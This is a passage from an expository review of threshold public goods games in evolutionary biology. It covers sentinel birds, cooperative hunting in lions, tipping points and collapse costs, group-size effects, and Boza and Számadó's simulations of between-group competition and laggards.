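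A feeding experiment on Arabian babblers partly supports this. Ostreiher, Mundry and Heifetz (2021), in *On the self-regulation of sentinel activity among Arabian babbler groupmates*, gave one or two birds in a group as much food as they wanted. Sentinels ended their watch sooner when another bird was also on guard, but the presence of another sentinel did not affect whether a bird began a watch. The researchers concluded that differing needs, rather than active coordination, may explain the orderly exchange of sentinels.

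Sentinels may not be making a sacrifice. Bednekoff (2001), in *Coordination of safe, selfish sentinels based on mutual benefits*, points out that a high perch gives a good view of danger and that meerkats were less likely to be killed on guard than while foraging. In his model of two animals, each watches for its own safety, and both do better by alternating when a warning reaches the other animal more than half the time. If warnings spread less well, both do better by watching together and then feeding together. So the game's assumption that a second volunteer gains nothing holds only when the first one's warnings reliably reach the other animal.

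Babblers raise a further difficulty because they compete to guard, whereas in Diekmann's game nobody would push a willing volunteer aside. Dattner, Zahavi and colleagues (2016), in *Competition over guarding in the Arabian babbler (Turdoides squamiceps), a cooperative breeder*, observed 12 groups and found that the dominant male guarded more than anyone else on 80% of days, often by displacing the male below him. They argue that guarding raises a bird's prestige. Another private benefit may be detecting rivals. Among sparrow weavers, dominant males spent 13% of their time on watch, compared with 1.7% for subordinate males, and dominant males watched more after hearing a recording of a strange male's song. Either benefit would make watching more worthwhile for the dominant male, and so make him the most likely volunteer.

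When a sentinel warns of a raptor, each Arabian babbler must either flee or stay exposed and call at the raptor, which may give up if enough birds call. *Do Arabian babblers play mixed strategies in a “volunteer's dilemma”?* (2021) examined whether the birds decide independently of one another, as they would at the mixed equilibrium. They did not in natural encounters. When they heard recorded alarm calls, the data were compatible with independent choices, but this does not show that the birds randomise.

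Changes in rank among the babblers also help distinguish a role from a fixed type. In four of the groups that Dattner and colleagues followed, the lower-ranking male evicted the dominant one. The new dominant male's guarding rose from 1.7 to 3.9 watches an hour without a matching change in his weight. A bird that had looked like a laggard became the main volunteer when his rank changed. Female lions, by contrast, keep the role they settle into when young.

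## When several contributors are needed: stable mixtures and sudden collapse

The volunteer's dilemma always ends in a mixture of contributors and laggards. But when k is larger than 1, several individuals must contribute at the same time before any of them gains. The balance view still holds, though under more conditions, because a stable mixture may never get started, and a small rise in the cost of contributing can destroy one that has lasted for generations.

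### When contributing pays

Suppose again that a share x of a large population are contributors and that groups of n form at random. Contributing is still worth b times the chance of being pivotal, minus c. A player is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members contribute. We can calculate the chance of this in three steps.

1. Pick k − 1 particular groupmates. The chance that all of them contribute and that the remaining n − k all hold back is x^(k−1) (1 − x)^(n−k).
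2. Count the ways of picking them. Mathematicians write this number as C(n − 1, k − 1). For two groupmates out of four it is 6.
3. Multiply the two. Contributing pays, on average, when C(n − 1, k − 1) x^(k−1) (1 − x)^(n−k) is greater than c/b.

In the running example, with n = 5 and k = 3, the chance of being pivotal is 6x²(1 − x)². It is 15% when a fifth of the population contributes, 37.5% when half does, and 15% again when four-fifths do. Since c/b is 0.3, contributing is better than not contributing only in the second case. With k = 1, the chance is (1 − x)^(n−1), as in the volunteer's dilemma.

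The condition predates its use in biology. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, credit it to the economists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal, who analysed private contributions to shared goods in 1984. Some biologists suspect that sorting individuals randomly into groups already introduces selection between groups, but Károlyi and Scheuring, in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, derive the same equation for individuals that never form separate groups.

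For any threshold above 1 and below n, the chance of being pivotal is zero when nobody contributes and zero again when everybody does. In between, it climbs to a single peak at x = (k − 1)/(n − 1). If the peak is higher than c/b, the curve crosses c/b twice:

- Below the first crossing, contributors earn less than laggards, and their share shrinks to nothing.
- Between the crossings they earn more, and their share grows.
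- Above the second crossing they earn less again, and their share falls back.

The first crossing is therefore a tipping point, from which the population moves away in either direction, and the second is a stable mixture. If the peak is below c/b, contributors do worse than laggards at every value of x and die out.

A result that Peña and colleagues worked out for a wide class of games rules out more complicated patterns. A player's gain from contributing can change sign as the number of other contributors rises from zero. There are at most as many interior resting points as sign changes, and if there are fewer, the difference is even. In the threshold game the gain goes from −c to b − c and back to −c, which is two sign changes, so there are two interior resting points or none.

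### Three players, two contributors

The smallest game of this kind has three players and a threshold of two, and Bach, Helvik and Christiansen (2006) solved it exactly in *The evolution of n-player cooperation*. A player is pivotal when one of the two others contributes and the other one doesn't, which has probability 2x(1 − x). Setting this equal to c/b gives the quadratic equation x² − x + c/(2b) = 0, and its two solutions are

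x = 1/2 ± 1/2 √(1 − 2c/b).

With c/b = 0.32 the square root is 0.6, so the tipping point is 0.2 and the stable share is 0.8. A population that starts with 30% contributors climbs to 80%, and one that starts with 10% loses them all. With c/b = 0.48 the two points are 0.4 and 0.6. At c/b = 0.5 both equal 0.5, and above that ratio the number under the square root is negative, so neither point exists.

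As the cost rises, the stable mixture disappears suddenly. At a cost of 0.48, 60% of the population still contributes and 65% of groups still reach the threshold, but at 0.51 the share of contributors falls towards zero. Bach and colleagues call this a catastrophe in the mathematical sense, a sudden change of outcome that follows a small change in conditions. They also point out that a few contributors who appear in a population of laggards cannot spread, however low the cost, unless their share starts above the tipping point.

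### The running example solved

For five players and a threshold of three, the equation is 6x²(1 − x)² = 0.3. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives x(1 − x) ≈ 0.224, so x is about 0.34 or 0.66. The chance of being pivotal peaks at 0.375, when x = 0.5. With b = 1, this peak is the collapse cost, the highest cost at which a stable mixture survives.

Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, give an approximation for games that are too large to solve by hand. If x* is the peak, (k − 1)/(n − 1), and G is the height of the curve there, the two points lie at roughly

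x* ± √( 2x*(1 − x*)/(n − 1) · (1 − c/(bG)) ).

They recommend this approximation for large groups, but here it gives 0.34 and 0.66, matching the exact answer to two decimal places. For three players with a threshold of two, it is exact. It is less accurate when the threshold is far from the middle. For five players with a threshold of two, it puts the stable share at 0.41 instead of 0.45.

At the stable mixture of 66% contributors, 78% of groups reach the threshold and the average payoff is 0.585. This is lower than the 0.70 people would get if everybody contributed, and the 0.82 they would average if every group had exactly three contributors. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, the stable mixture and full contribution give the same average payoff. Most of the shortfall from 0.82 comes from the 22% of groups that fail. Extra effort accounts for only a small part, since groups contain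 3.3 contributors on average and need three.

Random sorting accounts for some of this loss but not all of it. Among populations that sort at random, the average payoff peaks at 0.72, when 89% of individuals contribute. The remaining loss, from 0.72 to 0.585, arises because individual advantage sets the mixture. Archetti and Scheuring stress how small this loss can be. In their example, with ten players and a cost of 0.1, the payoff at the stable mixture is close to the best that any mixture could give. The loss is larger in the running example because costs are higher. Archetti and Scheuring add that moving the population closer to the group's optimum would require another mechanism, such as selection between groups.

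Contributors persist even though laggards earn exactly c more in every group that contains both types, because contributors are more often in successful groups. At the stable mixture, a contributor's group reaches the threshold 88.5% of the time and a laggard's group 58.5% of the time. The difference of 30 percentage points is the chance of being pivotal, so the expected gain from contributing exactly equals its cost of 0.3. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds inside every group can reverse when the groups are pooled.

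The argument fails if there is only one group. A population of five lions that always act together has no other groups in which contributors could do well, so the laggards earn more. Archetti and Scheuring report that contributing is always a disadvantage in populations below some critical size. In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually eliminates one of the types even when a stable mixture exists, but they note this can take so long, even in fairly small populations, that the two types coexist for practical purposes.

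### Collapse, and the difficulty of recovery

The table follows the running example as the cost of contributing rises.

| Cost of contributing | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Groups that reach the threshold | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 97% | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 91% | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 78% | 0.59 |
| 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 67% | 0.46 |
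| Just under 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | None | None | 0% | 0 |

Archetti and Scheuring write that once a stable mixture exists, the cost only slightly affects how much of the good the groups produce. That is fair for the top two rows, where doubling the cost lowers the success rate by six points. But the effect is much larger near the collapse cost, where a rise from 0.30 to 0.375 lowers the success rate from 78% to 50%, and any further rise lowers it to zero.

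If prey becomes more dangerous and the cost rises from 0.3 to 0.4, contributors die out. They do not come back if the danger passes and the cost returns to 0.3, because a population without contributors is stable at either cost. Recovery would need more than 34% of the population to start contributing at roughly the same time. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis, so some papers call the collapse cost the hysteresis point.

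A mixture can also collapse at costs below the collapse cost. De Jaegher notes that just below it, the stable share of contributors is only slightly above the tipping point, so a small accident can push the population below the tipping point. At a cost of 0.37, the stable share is 0.54 and the tipping point is 0.46, so losing one contributor in six would be enough to cause collapse. At a cost of 0.1, the population would have to lose more than four-fifths of its contributors. He concludes that, in practice, contribution may be absent over a wider range of costs than the equations imply.

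Similar barriers appear in models of other shared goods. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026), some contributors contribute extra towards a form of protection that works only when enough group members do the same. Making the protection more effective does not help these contributors spread while they are rare, because they cannot activate it. Once they are established, more effective protection can create a stable mixture of them and laggards.

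*Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) describes a way around the barrier. Its partial exploiters follow a "hump-shaped" strategy, and a group made up only of them falls just short of the production threshold. When nearly everyone in the population is a partial exploiter, a rare unconditional contributor almost always brings its group up to the threshold, and so can spread. Mixtures of the two types are possible in groups of three or more. The result suggests that the barrier depends on laggards who contribute nothing, and that cooperation may be easier to increase in a population that already contributes partially.

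### Low, middle and high thresholds

The next table compares the volunteer's dilemma with the running example and the stag hunt, in which everybody is needed. All three columns use n = 5, b = 1 and c = 0.3. The bottom four rows describe the stable state in which contributors survive.

| | One contributor needed (k = 1) | Three needed (k = 3) | All five needed (k = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can rare contributors spread? | Yes | No | No |
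| Does a mixture last? | Yes, with 26% contributors | Yes, with 66% contributors, if c is below 0.375 | No, everyone contributes or nobody does |
| Tipping point | None | 34% | 74% |
| Groups that fail | 22% | 22% | 0% |
| Contributions per group | 1.30 | 3.31 | 5 |
| Contributions wasted per group | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Average payoff (best possible group) | 0.70 (0.94) | 0.59 (0.82) | 0.70 (0.70) |

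In the volunteer's dilemma, the only wasted contributions are surplus ones, since a group that fails has no contributors. With a threshold of three, an average of about 0.96 contributions per group are wasted, of which about 0.58 are surplus and about 0.38 come from groups that fell short. In the stag hunt, no contributions are wasted once everybody contributes, but a population reaches that state only if nearly three-quarters of its members contribute at the start.

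Intuition suggests that a job gets harder to organise as it needs more hands. De Jaegher showed that, when the cost is fairly high, the hardest thresholds are the ones in the middle. His argument rests on the height of the peak in the chance of being pivotal, which is the collapse cost as a fraction of b:

C(n − 1, k − 1) · (k − 1)^(k−1) · (n − k)^(n−k) / (n − 1)^(n−1).

For the running example this is 6 × 4 × 4 / 256 = 0.375. For k = 2 and for k = 4 it is 0.42, and for k = 1 and k = 5 it is 1. With a cost of 0.4, the five possible thresholds therefore give these results:

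| Threshold | Collapse cost | Tipping point at c = 0.4 | Stable share at c = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | None | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.375 | – | None |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

If a hunt needs three people out of five, nobody ends up hunting. If the prey is larger and the hunt needs four of the five, a population in which 82% hunt is stable.

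The reason lies in how predictable random groups are. A player is most likely to be pivotal when the population contains about the right share of contributors for the threshold. If that share is close to zero or one, most groups look alike, and a player can count on groupmates being one contributor short of the threshold. If the share is a half, groups vary most, and many contributions make no difference to whether the threshold is met. De Jaegher compares this to drawing balls from an urn, where drawing exactly the expected number of white balls is more likely when nearly all the balls are white, or nearly all are black, than when the colours are evenly mixed.

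De Jaegher connects the result to the common-enemy hypothesis, which holds that harsh conditions make animals cooperate and goes back at least to Peter Kropotkin. Earlier models supported the hypothesis by assuming that each contribution matters more in a harsh environment. In De Jaegher's model, a pivotal contribution is always worth b, and a harsher environment, such as one with larger prey, raises the chance that a contribution is pivotal.

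Raising the threshold from three to four hunters helps contribution less than it appears to in the table, though, because the tipping point at four is a contributor share of 0.68. If every starting share is treated as equally likely, as De Jaegher does, the chance that contribution evolves is 82% when k = 2, zero when k = 3, 32% when k = 4 and 20% when k = 5. Contribution is more likely to evolve at thresholds of four or five than at three, but a population that starts without contributors stays without them at all three thresholds. His result better explains why contribution might persist at high thresholds than how it would begin.

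At lower costs, the effect of the threshold also depends on the measure, as De Jaegher acknowledges. When c = 0.3, the average payoff at the stable state is lowest for k = 3, but groups fail most often when k = 2 (26% of the time). The share of starting points that lead to contribution falls steadily as the threshold rises, from 100% for k = 1 to 26% for k = 5.

He predicts from the same reasoning that biologists should find jobs that need a few contributors, or nearly everybody, more often than jobs that need about half the group. Sentinels and cooperative hunting seem to fit, but he knows of no systematic survey, and observers have seen lions refrain from hunts. The prediction also assumes that individuals meet at random. In simulations where individuals interact mainly with their neighbours, contribution did best at intermediate thresholds, because contributors benefit most from living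 next to one another at those thresholds.

### Benefits that rise along a curve

The results above could depend on the threshold being perfectly sharp. Archetti and Scheuring tested this with a family of S-shaped benefit curves, in which the benefit rises slowly with the first contributors, quickly around the threshold and slowly again afterwards. The number s sets how steep the curve is. With i contributors, the benefit is b times (a(i) − a(0))/(a(n) − a(0)), where a(i) = 1/(1 + e^(s(k−i))). It runs from 0 when nobody contributes to b when everybody does. As s approaches zero, the curve becomes a straight line and the game becomes the linear one, in which contribution dies out. As s grows, the curve approaches a step.

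Between these extremes the game usually behaves like the threshold game, with a tipping point and a stable mixture. They concluded that the linear game, which had dominated research on cooperation, is a special case, and said they knew of no linear public goods outside laboratory experiments. The effects of enzymes, for example, usually level off as their concentration rises, and some kinds of enzyme produce S-shaped responses.

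Hauert and McAvoy's model helps to explain why an S-curve produces both a tipping point and a stable mixture. In the model, the return on the common pool changes steadily with the number of contributors, so the benefit curve bends only one way. If each additional contribution adds less than the one before, contributing is worthwhile when few others do it, which leads to a lasting mixture with no tipping point. If each adds more, contributing is worthwhile when many others do it, and there is a tipping point but no mixture. An S-curve bends upwards first and then downwards, so it has a tipping point on the lower part and a mixture on the upper part.

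Archetti and Scheuring found that steepness changes the position of the mixture only slightly unless the curve is almost straight. The position also changes little in the running example. If the curve is centred midway between two and three contributors and s = 4, two contributors bring 12% of the benefit and three bring 88%. At a cost of c = 0.3, the stable share is then 0.64, compared with 0.66 for a sharp threshold. With s = 2, two contributors bring 27% and three bring 73%, and at c = 0.2 the stable share is 0.78, compared with 0.76 for a sharp threshold.

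The collapse cost is more sensitive, falling from 0.375 with a sharp step to 0.344 with s = 4 and 0.293 with s = 2. At the running example's cost of 0.3, the curve with s = 2 therefore leaves no mixture. A contributor on a gentle curve always adds a little to the benefit, but seldom enough to cover the cost. Anyone who fits a threshold model to real animals therefore needs to know how sharp the threshold is, at least if the cost is near the point of collapse.

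### Larger groups

In the volunteer's dilemma, a larger group makes each member less likely to act and leaves the average payoff unchanged. With higher thresholds, adding members has two opposite effects on cooperation. It lowers the stable share of contributors, but it also lowers the tipping point, so cooperation can become established from a smaller initial share. *Group size effects in social evolution* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2018) shows this for games whose payoffs depend on the number of contributors and not directly on group size. For a threshold of three and a cost of 0.2, going from five members to six lowers the stable share from 0.76 to 0.63 and the tipping point from 0.24 to 0.20.

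Both effects arise because a larger group has another member who might contribute. When contributors are common, the extra member makes it more likely that the group already has enough, so each contribution is less likely to matter and the stable share of contributors falls. When contributors are rare, the extra member makes it more likely that the group is only one short, so each contribution is more likely to matter and contribution starts more easily.

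Increasing the group size can also remove the stable mixture of contributors and laggards. With a threshold of four and a cost of about 0.36, Peña and Nöldeke find a stable mixture in groups of five but none in groups of six.

Nöldeke and Peña showed that, for any fixed threshold above 1, the average payoff and the chance of success at the stable mixture both fall with every added member. This was the hard part to prove, because a larger group has more potential contributors but each is less willing to contribute, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. If the cost is too high, the mixture disappears past a critical group size. With a threshold of six and a cost of 0.2, for example, the largest group that can sustain one has 22 members. At lower costs there is no critical size, and the chance of success approaches a positive level as the group grows. For a threshold of three, this requires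 a cost of no more than about 0.27.

When the cost is very low (below about 0.10 for k = 3), adding members to a sufficiently large group raises the average number of contributors, so the group spends more total effort yet succeeds less often. Willingness to contribute, payoff and success also decline with group size in a version of the game that refunds contributions after a failed attempt, provided that the cost is low enough for the mixture to persist at any group size.

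These results hold the number of contributors fixed while the group grows. For some jobs it makes more sense to fix the number who may hold back. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, give the example of a hacker who scans an organisation and attacks only if enough employees have ignored the security rules. A company with ten times as many employees needs roughly ten times as many careful ones. Archetti had treated stalk formation in the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* as a volunteer's dilemma, but Peña and colleagues argue that the limit may be how many spores the structure can hold up, rather than how many cells the stalk needs.

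For a group of a given size the two games are identical. In a group of five, "at least three must contribute" and "at most two may hold back" are the same rule. The games diverge as the group grows, as the running example shows with c = 0.3:

| Group size | Rule | Tipping point | Stable share | Groups that succeed | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Either | 0.34 | 0.66 | 78% | 0.59 |
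| 7 | Three must contribute | 0.25 | 0.42 | 62% | 0.50 |
| 7 | Only two may hold back | 0.58 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.52 |
| 11 | Three must contribute | 0.19 | 0.21 | 43% | 0.37 |
| 11 | Only two may hold back | 0.79 | 0.81 | 66% | 0.42 |
| 12 | Either | None | None | 0% | 0 |

Both versions collapse at twelve members because they are mirror images of each other. A player is pivotal in the first when exactly two groupmates contribute, and in the second when exactly two do not.

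In the shirker's dilemma, the share of contributors rises with group size and approaches 100% in very large groups, provided that the cost is low enough for the mixture to persist, but the average payoff falls. The chance of success falls with group size at costs close to the collapse cost and rises at very low costs, depending on whether the share of contributors grows fast enough to keep up with the growing number required.

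Very large groups can do well this way when the cost of contributing is low. Peña and colleagues calculate that, with a cost of 0.1 and two members allowed to hold back, about 98% of groups succeed as group size approaches infinity. Almost everyone in such a population would contribute, but cooperation would be extremely fragile, because the tipping point rises along with the stable share of contributors. For the groups of eleven in the table, a fall from 81% contributors to 78% is enough to end contribution. As group size approaches infinity, the range of starting points that lead to cooperation shrinks to zero.

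## Laggards as part of the best mixture: selection between groups

When individual advantage sets the mixture, groups do much worse than they could. In the running example, members of such a group average 0.59, whereas members of a group with exactly three contributors average 0.82. The group-advantage view starts from this gap. If groups compete, a group with the right number of laggards should beat both a group with too many and a group with none.

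Boza and Számadó tested this idea with a simulation that combined the threshold game with competition between groups. Earlier models had covered only one or the other. They had in mind animals such as lions, whose prides hunt together and also fight neighbouring prides for land.

### How the simulation works

The simulated population has 10,000 or 12,500 individuals, which hunt in groups of five. Each individual inherits a chance of contributing to the hunt, anywhere from 0 to 1. An individual with a value of 1 always hunts, one with a value of 0 never does, and one with a value of 0.6 hunts three times in five. The program then repeats four steps hundreds of millions of times:

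1. A group plays the threshold game. Members who hunt pay c, and all five receive b if at least k of them hunted.
2. One member compares its payoff with a rival's. If the rival did better, the member may adopt the rival's chance of contributing. The probability of this is the gap between their payoffs divided by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs.
3. The whole group compares its average payoff with another group's, under the same rule. If the other group wins, copies of its members replace every member of the losing group.
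4. With a probability of 1%, an individual's chance of contributing mutates, typically by about 0.1.

Omitting step 2 or step 3 shows what each kind of competition does alone. Boza and Számadó also ran the simulation with two kinds of population, one thoroughly mixed and one whose members stay in place. They treated these as opposite extremes and noted that real lions and people fit neither.

| | Well-mixed version | Lattice version |
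| --- | --- | --- |
| Who hunts together | Five individuals picked at random, different every time | The five individuals who live at one site |
| Whom an individual compares itself with | Anyone in the population | A member of its own group |
| Which group a group competes with | Any group | A group at one of the eight nearest sites |

On the lattice, a group that takes over a neighbouring site copies itself there exactly, apart from mutations. A group with three reliable hunters and two reliable laggards therefore produces another with the same mix. In the well-mixed version, the members of a winning group scatter at the next step, so the successful combination breaks up even though its members' traits have spread.

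### Why an unneeded hunter weakens a group

If three hunters are enough, a group that sends five gets no more food, and the wasted effort lowers its average payoff from 0.82 to 0.70. Boza and Számadó describe this wasted effort as energy the group lacks when it has to fight for its territory.

The replacement rule turns these averages into chances of losing a site. The table shows the results for groups with different numbers of contributors, each facing a group with exactly three. It takes the largest possible gap to be 0.94, the difference between the best and worst group averages.

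| Contributors in the group | Average payoff | Chance that the group with three takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 87% |
| 1 | −0.06 | 94% |
| 2 | −0.12 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 13% |

A group with five contributors can never take over a group with three, because a takeover requires a higher average. But the group with five loses its site in only about one contest in eight, whereas a group that is one contributor short always loses. Competition between groups therefore selects much more strongly against a shortage of contributors than against a surplus.

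When Boza and Számadó write that laggards "contribute to the fitness of the group", they mean only that laggards avoid the cost of hunting, which raises the group's total payoff. If a laggard in a group with three hunters joined the hunt, it would lose 0.3 and nobody else's payoff would change. The hunters benefit only through the contest between groups, because copies of them spread along with copies of the laggards when their group wins.

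A laggard is also being compared with a fourth hunter, not with an empty place. Three hunters would each earn 0.7 with or without two laggards. Laggards are beneficial in this model because the group's size is fixed at five, and the group does better when a member stays at home than when that member hunts unnecessarily.

### Competition between individuals alone

Boza and Számadó first ran their simulation without contests between groups, to check it against the equations of Bach and colleagues. The two agreed closely. In both, the stable share of contributors rose with the threshold, and contribution collapsed at lower costs in larger groups. They followed this effect of group size up to groups of fifty.

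### Competition between groups alone

When only groups competed, the sudden collapse disappeared, and contributors survived at every cost that Boza and Számadó tried. The population still contained laggards unless the threshold was five out of five.

On the lattice, average contribution settled exactly at the threshold, so it was 60% when a job needed three people out of five. This is the paper's best evidence for the group-advantage view. It also suggests that the laggards were a distinct type. If all five members of a group hunted with the same probability, their average payoff would be highest if they hunted 89% of the time, since at 60% about a third of hunts would fail. An average of exactly 60% makes sense only if some individuals nearly always hunt and others nearly never do. Copying whole groups can preserve this split, as in the village where the same three neighbours go out every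 day.

Contribution was higher in the well-mixed version than under individual competition. A short calculation for the running example shows why, and why the collapse no longer occurred.

1. When one more member of a group hunts, the group's average payoff falls by c/n, because all n members share the cost in the average.
2. If that hunter is pivotal, every member gains b, so the average rises by b.
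3. Competition between groups therefore favours more hunting as long as the chance of being pivotal is above c/(nb). For an individual deciding alone, the chance has to be above c/b.

In groups of five, competition between groups has the same effect as cutting the cost of hunting to a fifth. The chance of being pivotal then has to exceed only 0.06 instead of 0.30, so the stable share of contributors is 89% and the tipping point is 11%. The collapse cost rises fivefold, from 0.375 to 1.875. This exceeds b, so the mixture survives any cost at which hunting could be worthwhile for the hunter.

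The same calculation shows that competition between groups does little to explain the laggards in the well-mixed version. Individual advantage alone leaves 34% of the population as laggards, and competition between groups reduces this to 11%. At that level, 90% of groups send four or five hunters when three would be enough. Groups form at random, so if exactly 60% of the population contributed, many groups would have too few hunters and fail. A few spare hunters reduce that risk with little extra effort. The remaining laggards raise the average payoff by only 0.02 compared with a population in which everybody hunts.

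Boza and Számadó's general statement that groups "optimize resource allocation" therefore means different things in the two versions of the model. On the lattice, groups have exactly as many hunters as the job needs. In the well-mixed version, the population has the best share of hunters possible when nobody controls who hunts with whom.

### Both kinds of competition together

When individuals and groups both competed, there was still no sudden collapse, and the population stayed mixed unless every member had to contribute. Boza and Számadó concluded that selection between groups need not favour the groups with the most contributors, although many biologists had assumed that it does.

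In the well-mixed version, adding competition between individuals lowered contributions. The calculation above extends to this case if each step contains one contest of each kind and payoffs are on the same scale in both. A group contest replaces five individuals, so it has a larger effect than an individual contest, and their combined effect is as if hunting cost a third as much.

| Cost of contributing | Stable share, individuals only | Stable share, groups only | Stable share, both |
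| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.78 | 0.66 |

With both kinds of competition, the mixture would collapse only at a cost of about 1.13, again higher than the benefit. Competition between groups does not remove the tipping point, but at a cost of 0.3 lowers it from 34% to 15%. A population without contributors would therefore still have none.

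On the lattice, adding competition between individuals raised the level of contribution above the threshold, which Boza and Számadó called somewhat counterintuitive. Individuals on the lattice compare themselves only with their groupmates, and a laggard always earns 0.3 more than a hunter in the same group, so hunters keep turning into laggards. If a group with exactly three hunters loses one, its average payoff drops from 0.82 to −0.12, whereas a group with four hunters that loses one goes from 0.76 to 0.82. A group in which everyone hunts has no laggard to copy, so it lasts until a mutation produces one. Groups with more hunters than they need are slightly less efficient but survive longer, which is probably why they became more common.

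If this explanation is right, competition within groups makes it useful to have fewer laggards than the task alone would allow. Having exactly three hunters is ideal only for groups whose members keep their habits.

### When defending the group is costly

In the model so far, every member of a group took part in contests over territory at no cost. Boza and Számadó then made defence voluntary. Each individual inherited a second trait, its chance of joining the defence, and paid a further cost if it joined. A group's strength became the average payoff of its defenders.

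Contribution to the hunt was unchanged when defence was free, but fell when defence cost 1, which equals the whole benefit of a successful hunt in the running example. The sudden collapse returned in the well-mixed version but not on the lattice. At intermediate costs, the population could divide into hunters and defenders.

The return of the collapse makes sense if few individuals are willing to defend their group. Competition between groups keeps hunting going at high costs, and in this version that competition depends on defence, which is also open to free riding. In the well-mixed version, a defender's effort benefits four individuals it will probably never meet again. On the lattice, a defender protects a group it continues to belong to, and the surviving copies of its groupmates carry the same traits.

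Boza's doctoral dissertation, *The role of polymorphism in the evolution and stability of cooperation* (2013), repeats the model with the same threshold of three in five and includes time series that show which groups won. In one well-mixed run with a hunting cost of 0.4 and a defence cost of 0.2, individuals mostly took part in both activities, and groups with four or five contributors won their contests.

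This seems to contradict the idea that extra hunters weaken a group. With a cost of 0.4, a group with exactly three reliable hunters averages 0.76 and a group with five averages 0.60. But the individuals in the simulation inherit a chance of hunting, and even a willing hunter may fail to turn up. If each willing member hunts nine times in ten and the others never do, the averages change considerably:

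| Willing hunters in the group | Hunts that succeed | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.63 |

If hunters are even slightly unreliable, a spare one is worth having, and the best group has one laggard instead of two. The costs of defence also affect contests in Boza's run, so unreliability may not fully explain the result, but it gives the same ranking of groups. Real hunters get injured, arrive late or lose the trail, so the best number of willing hunters in nature is probably above the minimum.

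### Benefits that rise along a curve

Replacing the sharp threshold with a steep S-curve changed little in Boza and Számadó's simulations unless every member had to contribute. In this version the chance that a hunt succeeds with m hunters is

1/(1 + e^(−s(m − k))),

where s sets the steepness. They compared collapse costs, which matched those for a sharp threshold when s was between 1 and 100, or only above 10 if all five had to hunt.

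The check supports the claim that a mixture can persist under individual competition. It doesn't show that laggards help their group, because they measured the collapse cost, which vanishes when groups compete, and used the sharp threshold in their main simulations of group competition. Whether a group benefits from laggards is more sensitive to the curve. Under their formula, a hunt with exactly k hunters succeeds half the time, however steep the curve is. In the running example, this gives the following group averages:

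| Contributors | Sharp threshold | S-curve, s = 4 | S-curve, s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The best group has four hunters and one laggard when the steepness s is 4, but no laggards when s is 2, because the fifth hunter then raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth more to the group than the cost of 0.06 per member. The best group changes from one laggard to none at s of about 2.7.

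Part of this comes from where the curve is centred. If its midpoint lies between two and three hunters, so that three usually succeed, the best group has four hunters at both of these levels of steepness. A group then still gains from having one laggard but loses from having a second. To show that real laggards benefit their group, biologists would need to measure how much each additional hunter improves the odds of success, and not only show that a single hunter usually fails.

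### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that average payoff decides contests. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* (Majolo and Romero, 2018) describes a different rule that experimenters often use with people in public goods games, where the group that contributes the most in total wins. *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* describes several such contests. In one, by Puurtinen and Mappes, two of six groups compete in each round, and the losers pay the winners twice the difference between the groups' total contributions. Competition raised contributions in all of the experiments the paper describes.

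Under that rule, a group with five contributors always beats a group with three, and laggards are only a handicap. Which rule is more realistic depends on what wins fights. The energy laggards save is an advantage if the fighters' condition matters most, but a laggard who holds back during the fight weakens the group if effort matters most.

The best-known laggard lions are hard to fit to this model because they lagged in territorial defence. In the version with compulsory defence, laggards avoid the hunt but fight as hard as everyone else. This version therefore fits the lions that Scheel and Packer saw refraining from hunts better than the females that hung back from recorded roars. The voluntary version allows individuals to avoid fights, but a group's score is the average payoff of its defenders, however many there are, so one well-rested laggard defending alone would count for more than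 five tired hunters defending together.

A second condition is that each hunter's cost stays the same however many others join in. If hunters divided a fixed amount of work, the surplus would disappear. Suppose that catching the prey takes a total of 0.9 units of effort. Three hunters would each spend 0.3 and five would each spend 0.18, and the average payoff would be 0.82 in both groups. As long as enough members hunted, laggards would make no difference to the average. Laggards therefore benefit a group most in jobs where the cost is mainly the risk or time of turning up, which extra workers do not reduce.

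Groups in the model also reproduce like organisms. The winner of a contest replaces every member of the losing group, none of whom flee or join the winners. Full replacement makes the lattice version precise, because a mixture of newcomers and survivors would not preserve the winning ratio of hunters to laggards. Takeovers are also frequent. Boza's figures imply 12,500 steps in a generation, and the lattice holds 2,500 groups, so each group faces about five contests per generation if every step includes one. If contests were much rarer, competition within groups would have more time between contests to reduce the number of hunters.

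All the simulations with group competition used groups of five. In larger groups, one unnecessary contributor lowers the average payoff less. A group of fifty that needs thirty hunters and sends thirty-one loses only 0.006 per member, and a group that sends exactly thirty would take over its site in fewer than one contest in a hundred. Selection could still remove groups that fail, but it would do little to remove the last few surplus hunters.

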